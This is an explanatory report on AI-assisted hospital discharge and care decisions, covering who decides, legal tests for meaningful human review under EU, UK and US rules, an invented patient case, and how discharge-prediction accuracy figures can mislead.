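# Human confirmation and social-work judgement in AI-assisted discharge and care decisions

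## Who decides on discharge and care, and where AI enters

A discharge decision covers when a patient leaves hospital, where they go and what support they receive. Hospitals now use software to estimate when patients will be ready to leave, draft the paperwork and prioritise which patients staff should see first. Insurers and public agencies use related programs to decide how much care they will pay for afterwards. Clinical and social-work guidance accepts such tools provided that a qualified person makes or confirms the decision. Responsibility for the decision rarely lay with one person before the software was introduced, and what this condition requires depends on who was responsible for each part.

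### Ready to leave, with nowhere safe to go

A patient can be well enough to leave hospital and still have no safe place to go. Doctors judge whether she needs a hospital bed, but she may also need help with stairs or washing at home, which may take days to arrange. The King's Fund, a health think tank, counted nearly 13,000 patients a day in this position in England in 2025/26, filling close to one in ten hospital beds. It puts the cost at £2.7 billion for the year and blames stretched community and social care services and administrative bottlenecks. Age UK, a charity for older people, calculates that 57% of those who could leave on a typical day were still in hospital, and that most of them were old.

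Delays in discharge harm patients. NHS England, which oversees the country's health service, lists loss of strength, infection, delirium and falls among the risks, and says they grow with every extra day. A hurried or badly matched discharge also does harm, and a poor match can mean too much care as well as too little. The government's statutory *Hospital discharge and community support guidance* (2024) cites a study of 10,400 people's care pathways. Among patients whose discharge ran late, between 32% and 54% went to a setting that did not suit their needs, and 92% of those got more intensive care than they needed. The figures cover only delayed patients, so they cannot show how often a prompt discharge leaves someone with too little care.

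Patients can get more care than they need simply because staff start planning their discharge too late. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US federal insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Its manual for hospital inspectors, *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026), describes a patient who wants to go home and could manage there with community services. Staff notice too late that she needs a discharge plan, and they send her to a nursing facility because a place there is quicker to arrange.

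### Who decides what

The doctor orders the discharge. NHS England states as a principle that discharge is "a clinical decision, not an administrative one". In its model, a senior clinician, normally a consultant, reviews each new patient within 6 hours by day or 14 hours overnight. The patient's plan then includes an expected date of discharge and physical and functional criteria specific to that patient. Under "criteria-led discharge", which NHS England wants as the default, a nurse or therapist may send the patient home without the doctor present once the patient meets criteria that a senior clinician agreed in advance. Hospitals thus already use written criteria that can apply a clinician's judgement days after it was made, with a member of staff checking that the patient meets them.

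The case manager, a nurse or social worker who coordinates a patient's stay, discharge and onward care, arranges the departure. In England, complicated cases go through a care transfer hub, a team drawn from health, social care, housing and voluntary services, which assigns a member of its staff to each patient. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service, asks for a single practitioner to coordinate the discharge and take part in every decision about the plan, with a named replacement for absences. Hospital social workers take on people whose circumstances are complex. They discuss the risks of each option with the patient, and they know the law on mental capacity and protection from abuse, as well as what services exist outside the hospital. Their work goes beyond making arrangements, because what they learn about a patient's home can change where the patient goes.

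In England, according to the *Hospital discharge and community support guidance*, a patient with mental capacity (the ability to make this particular decision at this time) will in most cases decide what support she has after discharge, even if professionals disagree. She may also refuse care altogether, and an unwise choice is not enough to show that she lacks capacity. But she has no right to stay in a hospital bed she no longer needs, even while she waits for the option she prefers. If she lacks capacity, someone else must decide in her best interests, choosing only among options that are suitable and available at the time. In the United States, patients may choose among the providers that take part in Medicare, and a hospital that cannot arrange a patient's choice must record the reason and explain it to her.

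The planned care also has to be funded. An insurer's decision about whether to pay for care, or to continue paying for it, is a coverage decision. CMS expects hospitals to coordinate with insurers, and with the state agencies that run Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), so that the care in the plan is approved and available. Medicare sets its own limits on how private insurers may make these decisions. In England, the local council assesses whether a person's needs qualify for support and, where necessary, what they can afford to contribute. The health service funds "continuing healthcare" for some people with the most complex or unpredictable needs. A decision about one person's eligibility or level of care is a case decision. The payer does not discharge the patient, but its refusal to fund care can rule out the option that everyone at the bedside had agreed on.

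### What the law asks of hospitals

To take part in Medicare, American hospitals must meet a federal regulation on discharge planning, 42 CFR 482.43. GPO's *42 CFR § 482.43* (2020) makes patients and their caregivers "active partners" in planning. Early in the stay, a hospital must identify patients who are likely to come to harm without a proper plan and evaluate their needs. It must also evaluate any other patient if she, her representative or her doctor asks. The evaluation covers the services the patient will probably need, including non-medical ones, whether those services exist, and whether she can get them. Staff must discuss the results with her and revise the plan if her condition changes.

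A registered nurse, social worker or other qualified person must develop the discharge planning evaluation or supervise whoever does. CMS wants them to understand the clinical, social, financial and physical factors that affect care after discharge. In RACmonitor's *Updates to CMS CoP Interpretive Guidelines*, Tiffany Ferguson, a licensed social worker who heads a care management company, concludes that discharge planning is a specialised clinical function, not a clerical task. Ferguson's profession stands to benefit from that reading, but the list of required knowledge supports it.

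Since July 2025 the regulation has also required hospitals to have written procedures for transferring patients and to train staff on them every year. This addition moved the older provisions on post-acute care (the nursing, rehabilitation or home care that follows a hospital stay) from paragraph (c) to paragraph (d). CMS allows some leeway on timing, so inspectors will not cite a hospital that identifies its at-risk patients at least 48 hours before discharge, as long as late planning did not delay anyone's discharge or put a patient in the wrong setting.

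England's equivalent is shorter and looser. Section 74 of the Care Act 2014, as amended from July 2022 by the *Health and Care Act 2022*, applies when a hospital trust thinks an adult patient is likely to need care and support after leaving. As soon as is feasible after discharge planning begins, the trust must take "any steps that it considers appropriate" to involve the patient and any unpaid carer. The 2022 Act also removed a requirement to assess long-term needs before discharge. This allowed "discharge to assess", in which people leave hospital first, recover with short-term help, and have their long-term needs assessed afterwards.

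National guidance fills in the detail by sorting discharges into four pathways:

- Pathway 0: home, with no new care needs.
- Pathway 1: home, with new or additional support.
- Pathway 2: a short-term community bed for recovery.
- Pathway 3: a new care home place, in exceptional circumstances only.

Hospital staff should also find out whether relatives are willing and able to provide care, rather than assume they are. NICE adds that nobody should have to decide about long-term residential care in a crisis, and that pressure on beds should not lead to unplanned discharges.

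Neither regulation 482.43 nor section 74 mentions software. The American rule comes closer to requiring human judgement, because a qualified person must develop or supervise the evaluation, no matter who or what wrote the first draft.

### Four ways in for software

The best-known kind of tool predicts a discharge date or destination. It uses machine learning to find patterns in the records of past patients and apply them to a new one. Jean Halpin, chief operating officer of the American hospital Grant Medical Center, describes an example in TechTarget's *How can AI help predict, automate hospital discharge?*. The product, Qventus Inpatient Solution, estimates a discharge date from clinical notes, history and laboratory results, and updates it as the patient's health changes. Staff review the date and record whether they agree. Halpin reports that excess stays fell by nearly 1,400 days, but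 this is a customer's own figure, with no comparison hospital. In England, a predicted destination is in effect a guess at the discharge pathway.

Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text, use the patient's record to draft discharge summaries, referrals and handover notes for a clinician to check. NHS England supports using AI tools to prepare discharge documents where clinically appropriate and under proper governance. Even a draft that recommends nothing can influence decisions about the patient, because the family doctor, the care agency and the insurer may know the patient only from the document.

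A ranked worklist sets the order in which staff get to people. The ranking may come from a machine-learning score, such as a predicted risk of readmission, or from a simple sort by expected discharge date. At Grant, the physical therapy, imaging and laboratory teams use the software's recommendations to choose which patients to test first. NHS England encourages case management tools that track each delayed patient, the reason for the delay and the person responsible for resolving it. Such tracking doesn't require prediction. American hospitals must already screen for patients who need a discharge evaluation and document the basis of their criteria, so screening is an obvious place for a ranking tool.

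The last tool is a rule that assigns a level of care. An assessor enters answers to set questions, the program adds up points, and the total puts the person in a band with a set number of care hours or amount of money. People wrote these fixed rules, and the same answers always give the same result. The program learns nothing from one case to the next, though statisticians may have set the points from past data, which slightly blurs the line between fixed rules and rules learned from data. England's "criteria to reside", the national test of whether someone needs an acute hospital bed, are a paper-based example of a fixed rule, and clinicians apply them alongside their own judgement.

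Predictions, drafts and worklists normally count as decision support, meaning software that informs a person's decision. A level-of-care rule can also be decision support, but it becomes an automated decision when no one both weighs the result and has the power to change it. A points table from the 1990s can leave an assessor less discretion than the newest language model does, so the technique alone does not determine which category a system belongs to. Product names do not help much either. Halpin's hospital gets a date, a summary and help with priorities from one product, and calls all of it AI.

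### An invented patient: Mrs Baird

Mrs Baird and the tools in this example are invented. She is 82 and has had surgery to repair a hip she broke in a fall at home. Her husband has dementia, and until the fall she cooked for him, gave him his tablets and made sure he did not wander. A tool predicts that she will be discharged home on day five.

The prediction appears in her record on day one. Her doctor may adopt it as the expected discharge date or set another. Once a date is set, the pharmacy prepares her medicines, the therapists plan their sessions and someone books transport to meet it. By day three, changing the date would take some effort, even if nobody had argued for it.

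Meanwhile, a worklist ranks the ward's patients for the social worker. The software predicts that Mrs Baird will be home within the week, so her case looks simple and she drops towards the bottom. If the social worker first reaches her on the afternoon of day four, less than 48 hours remain before discharge. Her situation is then close to the example in CMS's manual of a patient who goes to a nursing facility because it is quick to arrange.

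Suppose instead that a case manager opens the evaluation on day two. A language model has already written "lives with husband" in the draft social history. That is accurate, but a hurried reader will assume he can help her. Talking to Mrs Baird for ten minutes would correct that assumption. Under the English guidance, staff should ask whether he is willing and able to care for her, and recognise that a patient may have caring duties of her own. He may need an assessment and some support before she can safely come home.

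By day five, the surgical team is satisfied because the patient can walk with a frame and her pain is under control. A doctor signs the discharge, or a nurse discharges her under the agreed criteria. She meets those criteria if they cover walking and pain but leave out her husband.

She wants to go home because he is there. Staff may think a short stay in a rehabilitation bed would be safer, but they cannot impose it if she has capacity. They can offer care visits, equipment and help for him. She cannot insist on keeping the hospital bed until a care worker is free.

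The care she actually gets depends on who pays for it. In the United States, her insurer decides whether to cover a nursing facility or home visits, and for how long, perhaps using its own prediction. In England, she may get some weeks of recovery support before the council assesses her long-term needs. If an agency scores those needs by a fixed rule, her answers determine her level of care. If the form covers only what she can do for herself, her score will be the same whether or not the husband she lives with is healthy.

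## What counts as a human decision

In every version of Mrs Baird's discharge, a doctor, nurse or assessor signs the paperwork. The signature shows who is answerable, but it is poor evidence that anyone weighed her case and could have sent her somewhere else. Lawmakers and regulators in Europe and the United States have tried to define what else they expect from the person who signs, and their definitions differ enough that the same discharge can meet one and fail another.

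### Confirming, reviewing, overriding, appealing

Decision support leaves the decision to a person, but people use predictions in quite different ways, and the popular phrase "a human in the loop" covers all of them.

Human confirmation means that a named person approves an AI output before it takes effect. The person can do this with one click, which may follow an hour's thought or none. The order that reaches the pharmacy looks the same in both cases.

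Human review means that someone examines the case itself and has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. A case manager who confirms that the software has the correct age and operation for Mrs Baird has only checked its inputs. To review the case, the case manager has to find out whether Mrs Baird can manage at home, which the software may have no data on.

An override replaces the software's result with a different one. Hospitals can count overrides easily, but the count doesn't show how carefully staff review cases. A ward with no overrides may have excellent software or inattentive staff. A manager short of beds could bring every predicted discharge date forward by a day without opening a record. Someone who examines a case carefully and agrees with the software has reviewed it without overriding anything.

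An appeal is a challenge to a decision already made, brought by the patient or on her behalf, and the harm may have begun by then. If Mrs Baird goes home on a Friday and her husband wanders out of the house on Saturday night, an appeal that succeeds the following Wednesday can get her more help, but it can't prevent what happened on Saturday. An appeal also depends on her knowing that there is a decision to challenge, suspecting that it is wrong and being well enough to argue. Review before discharge protects patients who would never complain. And if the person who hears the appeal reads the same summary and accepts the same score, two people have confirmed the decision without reviewing it.

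### What a real review needs

In its draft chapter on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives criteria for "meaningful human involvement". The reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still be changed, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system and its limits, and consider the relevant data. Older ICO advice and American guidance on medical software add points about time pressure and staff who disagree. Together, these sources suggest six conditions: access to the facts of the case, competence, time, authority to differ, freedom from penalty for differing, and a recorded reason.

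A reviewer who sees only the software's output has nothing to compare it with. Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* summarises earlier guidance from the ICO and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Under that guidance, reviewers consider all the available input data and any additional factors. The latter matter most for Mrs Baird, because her husband's dementia may not be among the inputs. Without access to the facts, even a careful reviewer tends to reach the same answer as the software, because they start from the software's account of the case.

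A competent reviewer understands both the patient's situation and the tool. A surgeon can judge a repaired hip but may have little idea of the demands of looking after someone who has dementia and uses a walking frame. A social worker would recognise those demands at once but may not know that the tool has no information about relatives' health. A reviewer who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones has little reason to do anything but accept what the tool recommends.

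The reviewer needs enough time and an early enough start. The ICO wants the reviewer involved before the organisation applies the decision and while the recommendation can still change. A review on the afternoon of day four technically satisfies this, but by then staff have already arranged most of her discharge. A reviewer with very few minutes can catch a wrong name or an impossible date, though probably not an accurate but misleading phrase such as "lives with husband".

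A person's authority to decide differently is easier to check, because job descriptions and software permissions usually specify it. A nurse who has to discharge anyone who meets the agreed criteria may notice trouble at the patient's home, but she can only pass on a comment. Assessors using Australia's home-care algorithm are in a similar position because they cannot change its results.

Staff can also have the authority to override an AI system but be penalised for using it. In 2019 the ICO advised that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO also told organisations to give staff the incentives and support to override when necessary. The penalty can be informal. A manager may demand an explanation for every override but not for agreements,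 or overriding may require a ten-minute form when accepting takes a second. In those conditions, a reviewer may see an error and have the power to correct it, but still let it through.

The ICO also wants organisations to record how the person was involved. Without a record, nobody else can tell a real review from an idle click. A record that gives reasons is more useful than a ticked box. For example, "Agree, husband can help" would show a colleague, or someone hearing an appeal, what the reviewer had got wrong about the Bairds.

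These conditions apply to each patient. The ICO does not accept occasional spot checks, since the cases between the checks get no human involvement. It also does not count the people who designed the system, because they did their work long before the patient's case arose, or a person who only types in the data. This last exclusion matters for level-of-care scoring, where an assessor may spend an hour with someone but contribute only the answers used to calculate the result.

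### Four ways to discharge Mrs Baird

In each of these variants, the software predicts that Mrs Baird will go home on day five with no new support, and her husband has dementia.

In one case, the software opens a discharge order for Mrs Baird with every field already filled in: home, no services, transport at two o'clock. The doctor signs it between operations. She has the authority to change any field, and she knows Mrs Baird's hip is healing. If she signs because nothing looks odd, she has confirmed the order but not reviewed the case, which would mean first finding out how Mrs Baird will cope. Her signature would look the same in both cases. The pre-filled form also makes the order easier to accept than to change, since accepting it takes a click and changing the destination means phone calls and an explanation.

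A manager may instead have a list of thirty patients, ten minutes to review it, and a button that approves every predicted date and destination at once. That allows twenty seconds per patient, and in practice the manager opens three records and presses the button. Checking those three may give the manager some useful evidence of the software's general quality. But Mrs Baird's record was not among them, so nobody reviewed her case, even though the log shows a name and a time against it.

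The variant with the summary is harder because the reviewer is conscientious. A case manager with training and authority spends twenty-five minutes on the file and records her reason. Nobody would blame her for changing the plan. But she is reading a summary drafted by a language model, which left out an ambulance crew's note that the husband seemed confused. She approves the discharge because there is "someone at home to help". Five of the six conditions hold, but the decision is still wrong. She could have learned of the husband's confusion by opening the ambulance note or asking Mrs Baird. If nobody had written it down, she could have learned of it only by asking.

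In the last variant, no social worker ever sees Mrs Baird's name. The software ranks forty patients by how complicated their discharges are likely to be. The social worker reaches fifteen of them, and Mrs Baird stays in thirty-first place until she leaves. A doctor still signs her discharge, perhaps after checking her hip carefully, but her low ranking meant that no social worker would review her circumstances at home. The six conditions cannot apply because that review never took place. Some patients will be low on any list, with or without software, so the useful safeguards are to have a person choose the cut-off and to have someone regularly check the patients below it.

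### When a score is already the decision

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces Europe's legal test to a French law of 1978, which stopped courts from basing decisions that involved an assessment of human behaviour on automated processing alone. An EU directive generalised the idea in 1995, and since 2018 it has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

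Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the decision uses health data, an organisation may rely on one of these exceptions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest laid down in law, and with suitable safeguards in place. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can also demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

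A rule that covers only "solely" automated decisions could be avoided by having someone click to approve them. According to Rijo, the EU's data protection authorities rejected this in guidelines from 2017, under which a decision is still solely automated if the human review is only a token one. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) then dealt with a less obvious way around the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling.

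SCHUFA is a German company that gives banks a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked for the data behind it, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

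The Court held that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met. First, there must be a decision, which the Court read broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing. The Court looked at how SCHUFA produced the score and did not examine what bank staff did with it afterwards. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. This condition was met because the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. So where a bank "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

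The Court was worried that if only the bank decided anything, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally could not, because it lacked the information. The argument depends heavily on the facts about banks. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional law commentary, observes that a factual finding turns the score into a decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the ruling as covering cases where people take part but nearly always follow the score. On that reading, the same score could count as a decision at one bank and as advice at another.

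A company that predicts patients' discharge destination or length of care is in a similar position to SCHUFA, and the hospital or insurer using the prediction is in the bank's. If staff follow the prediction in almost all cases, a European court could treat it as the decision, however many people signed afterwards. American insurers have used nH Predict, which estimates how long patients will need care, in roughly this way, but US law governs that use. Two things weaken the comparison. Staff may follow a prediction because they checked it and found it right, and the Court did not have to distinguish that from deference. And if a hospital builds its own tool, the prediction and the decision come from the same organisation, so the question is again whether its staff took a meaningful part.

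A later ruling, C-203/22 in 2025, strengthened the right to an explanation. Rijo reports that organisations must describe the procedure and principles they actually applied, and that an organisation claiming trade secrecy must submit the claim to a regulator or court. Regulators have also begun to enforce Article 22. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber has appealed, and told Biçer (2026) that people are now involved in such decisions (*Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). The authority had found the deactivations fully automated, so the case does not settle how much human involvement is enough.

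The text of Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed GDPR reforms that would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the Council, where member states negotiate, appeared to drop that change. The Council agreed its position in October 2026, and White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks between the institutions must wait until Parliament agrees its own position.

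### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning automated evaluation of characteristics such as a person's health or behaviour. Automated prediction of a patient's discharge destination fits that definition.

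Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the Act as turning a ban with exceptions into permission with safeguards for most personal data. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Much of the protection is therefore a form of appeal after the decision. The Act treats health data more strictly. A significant decision that relies even partly on health data must have meaningful human involvement, with two exceptions. The first is when the decision rests entirely on data whose use the person has explicitly consented to. The second is when the decision meets a test of substantial public interest and is also either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Mrs Baird's discharge relies on her medical record, so the old presumption against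 full automation still applies to her.

The same section of the Act contains a much weaker definition for the intelligence services. Under that definition, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives a human no opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision made with an approve-all button would not count as entirely automated. Parliament chose the stronger wording for everyone else, but it also let ministers specify, in regulations that Parliament must approve, which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

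The ICO's draft guidance leaves unclear whether software that uses a points table to set care hours is making a decision. The ICO does not count a program as making a decision if it only applies a rule people have already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A points table is also a rule that people set, but it is used to evaluate personal information, and one of the ICO's examples of an automated decision is a system that works out whether someone qualifies for a benefit and how much to pay. Care scoring looks much more like the benefit example. That example involves profiling, though, so an agency with a very simple table has some grounds to argue that its software only applies a rule.

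None of this guidance is final. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* puts the code's start no earlier than 2027. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

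### Oversight as a design requirement in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

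These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* places medical devices in the later group.

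Only some discharge tools will count as high-risk under the Act. Its list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential services, including healthcare. A program that scores someone for publicly funded home care fits that description well. A program that only estimates a discharge date for a ward may not count as high-risk, unless it is part of a medical device that needs outside assessment.

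### The American test for decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted decision-support programs that meet four criteria, which the FDA interprets in its final guidance of January 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Under the fourth criterion, the maker must intend the program to let a health professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations" (statute quoted in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*), so that the professional does not rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating a patient.

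According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, intended patients, required inputs and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The software should also give the professional relevant information about the individual patient, including what is known and unknown, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. For Mrs Baird, a screen that displayed "husband's ability to provide care: not known" could prompt the professional to ask whether he can care for her, whereas "lives with husband" would discourage that question by implying that he can.

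Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA also considers how urgent the professional's decision is and how automated the software is, according to another National Law Review article. A recommendation that arrives two minutes before the decision is due is hard to review, however good the explanation. However, the consultancy Hardian Health finds in *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* that the new version more explicitly permits software to offer a single recommendation, so a pre-filled order with one destination would not fail for that reason alone.

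The test classifies software but does not regulate how clinicians use it. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), software that meets the criteria is exempt, and the FDA regulates the rest as devices. A hospital's software stays in the same category even if a doctor never opens the explanation. Much discharge software may not be subject to the test at all, because the Cures Act separately exempts software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including admissions and determining eligibility for health benefits.

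### Which test catches which discharge

Under all these rules, the power to disagree with the software is necessary, but the rules differ on where to look for it. Article 22 and the UK Act apply to how an organisation reached its decision about a particular person. Article 14 and the FDA test apply mainly to what the product makes possible, even if nobody carries out the review it allows. The table assumes that each law covers the tool and that the effect on Mrs Baird is significant.

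| Variant | GDPR Article 22 | UK 2025 Act with the ICO's draft | EU AI Act Article 14 | FDA test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled order, signed unread | Caught as a token review, if someone can prove it | Caught, because the doctor did not assess the case | Missed if she could have changed it | Missed if the basis was there to read |
| Approval of a batch | Caught | Caught, because each case needs involvement | Caught if the design prevents real oversight | Caught if the screen gives no basis for each patient |
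| Summary without the dementia | Probably missed | Uncertain | Partly caught, through the duty to make limits understandable | Partly caught, if the software should have flagged the unknown |
| Worklist that never showed the case | Possibly caught, by extending SCHUFA | Possibly caught, if the ranking is a decision | Mostly missed | Missed |

The batch is the easiest case under every test. For the pre-filled order, the law is clearer than the evidence. Data Protection Report describes the ICO's 2019 advice that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed the cases, because their decisions may legally count as solely automated. The hospital therefore needs records showing that reviewers assessed the cases, not just their signatures.

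The summary shows a weakness in the ICO's newer wording. Under the draft, the reviewer should take into account the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based". Mrs Baird's discharge was not based on her husband's dementia, because nobody involved knew about it, so a reviewer who never considered it would still meet the criterion, read literally. The earlier guidance covers her case better because it refers to additional factors, and the final version could restore that reference in a few words.

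The question for the worklist is whether a patient's place in the queue counts as a decision. The ICO's draft defines a decision as a conclusion, reached after some analysis, that may influence what people do next, and it lists access to medical interventions and essential services among the possible significant effects. The SCHUFA reasoning also supports treating the ranking as a decision if patients in the lower half almost never get a visit, just as applicants with poor scores almost never got a loan. A hospital would reply that the ranking only orders the work and that a doctor decided on the discharge. Both descriptions are accurate, and the ruling doesn't settle which one applies, because it concerned a score that one company sold to another. The UK Act's duty to inform people about automated decisions would help Mrs Baird only if the hospital had already accepted that the ranking was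 an automated decision.

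## What discharge-prediction and record-summary tools produce

A case manager who sees "home, day five" on Mrs Baird's record needs to know what information the prediction is based on and how often such predictions are wrong. A headline accuracy figure is less informative than its size suggests. When a tool drafts a record summary, she can check what the summary contains far more easily than what it leaves out.

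### From past patients to a score

*A systematic literature review of predicting patient discharges* describes models built to predict where patients will go, how long they will stay and how many will leave at once. Developers of such a tool start with the records of discharged patients. They choose the inputs, which are the facts the program will have about each patient, and label every record with the outcome the program has to predict. For a tool that predicts dates, the label is typically the length of the stay, and for one that predicts destinations, it is the place the patient went.

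*Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay* (Duckworth, Burns and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for a large hospital in Southampton, England, that predicts which of England's four discharge pathways a patient will need. It was trained on the last pathway the clinical team entered before each patient left. Its inputs include the patient's age, how they arrived, what emergency staff recorded about them, and any earlier stays and discharge plans, all of which are available at admission, before the hospital has settled on a treatment. The model does not use free text, so a doctor's note that Mrs Baird's husband has dementia would not change her predicted pathway.

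The team trained the model on 29,084 past stays. The model consists of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors the earlier ones made in predicting the labels. The team then tested it on 9,177 stays by patients who were not in the training data.

For a new patient, the model produces a probability for each pathway. Suppose it gave Mrs Baird a 75% chance of going home without support and a 25% chance of needing some kind of care. The hospital alerts the social worker if the chance of needing care reaches a threshold, which someone has usually set long before Mrs Baird arrives. She gets a visit if the threshold is 20% but not if it is 30%, in which case her record may show only "home". With a lower threshold, staff find more of the patients who need help but also visit more who don't. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore deciding how many unnecessary visits to accept for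 each patient found.

### What 88% accuracy can mean

NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, has a tool that predicts only whether a patient will go to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and rehabilitation. The group's *Faster Discharge Planning Has Potential to Reduce Patient Stress* reports that the tool is 88% accurate. The study, published in *npj Health Systems* in 2026, used the records of 4,000 patients in general medicine.

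The tool first uses a language model to extract information on seven risk factors from the long note that a doctor writes at admission. These factors include the patient's living situation and ability to perform daily tasks. Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, also lists social support, cognitive status and admission location. A second model then makes the prediction from the resulting summary, which is 94% shorter than the note.

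The researchers trained nine candidate models for the second step on data from 3,000 patients and tested them on the other 1,000, according to a later account from NYU Langone Health. The models did better with the summaries than with the full notes. However, nearly all the full notes were too long for the models to process, so some of the improvement may have come from the summaries being short enough to process.

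NYU Langone does not define "accuracy" or break the figure down, but the term usually means the share of patients a model classified correctly. About 15% of NYU Langone's patients go to skilled nursing facilities, so a rule that predicted "no" for everyone would be right 85% of the time without identifying any of the patients who go to one. A tool with 88% accuracy would classify 30 more patients correctly per 1,000 than that rule.

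Sensitivity and positive predictive value are more informative than accuracy. Sensitivity is the share the tool had flagged among patients who went to a nursing facility. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who went to one. The table compares the "no" rule with two invented tools, both 88% accurate, on 1,000 patients, 150 of whom go to a nursing facility.

| | Correct predictions | Nursing patients found | Sensitivity | Patients flagged | Positive predictive value |
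|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" for everyone | 850 | 0 of 150 | 0% | 0 | Undefined |
| Tool A (invented) | 880 | 60 of 150 | 40% | 90 | 67% |
| Tool B (invented) | 880 | 120 of 150 | 80% | 210 | 57% |

Tool B finds twice as many of the patients who will need a nursing place as Tool A does, but it also raises 90 false alarms, compared with Tool A's 30. Tool B is clearly better if a flag only prompts staff to start the paperwork early, but the false alarms do more harm if a flag leads someone to warn a family to expect a nursing facility.

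The case manager also needs to know how far to trust a prediction of "home". Tool A predicts home for 910 patients, but 90 of them (about one in ten) go to a nursing facility. Tool B predicts home for 790 patients, and 30 of them (about one in 26) go to a nursing facility.

People also use "accuracy" loosely for the c-statistic, or AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who went to a nursing facility than to one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The c-statistic measures how well the model ranks patients, without using a threshold, so it can differ considerably from the share of correct predictions. Bhatia's model of discharge to post-acute facilities, for example, had a c-statistic of 0.875 but predicted the right destination for 81.2% of patients. If NYU Langone's 88% were a c-statistic, the model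 could classify well over or well under 880 of every 1,000 patients correctly.

The NYU researchers also asked nurse case managers to read the summaries, without seeing the model's predictions, and judge whether each patient had gone to a nursing facility. Nurses were 13.5 times more likely to flag a patient if the model had rated that patient high-risk. This is decent evidence that the summaries contain the kind of information an experienced nurse would use, although the ratio does not show how often the nurses and the model disagreed.

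But the nurses worked from the same short summary as the model. If that summary listed Mrs Baird as "lives with husband" and left out his dementia, a nurse and the model could easily agree that she should go home, and both be wrong. To test for this error, the researchers would have had to give the nurses the full record or let them see the patient.

The most predictive terms were "nursing home" and "SAR" (subacute rehabilitation), which both refer to the kind of place the model was trying to predict. A doctor may write "nursing home" because the patient already lives in one, or "SAR" because the doctor expects the patient to need it. In those cases the tool adds little to what the admitting doctor already knew, though it could still alert a discharge team that had not read the note.

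NYU Langone has since made the tool available in its electronic record system for internal medicine patients. Predictions expire after five days so that staff do not plan from outdated information. William Small, the study's first author, acknowledges that the tool still misses information, and the team is looking at notes from the emergency department, physical therapists and wound care nurses. Small hopes for a randomised trial that would show the prediction in some cases and hide it in others, which would be a much better test of whether it helps.

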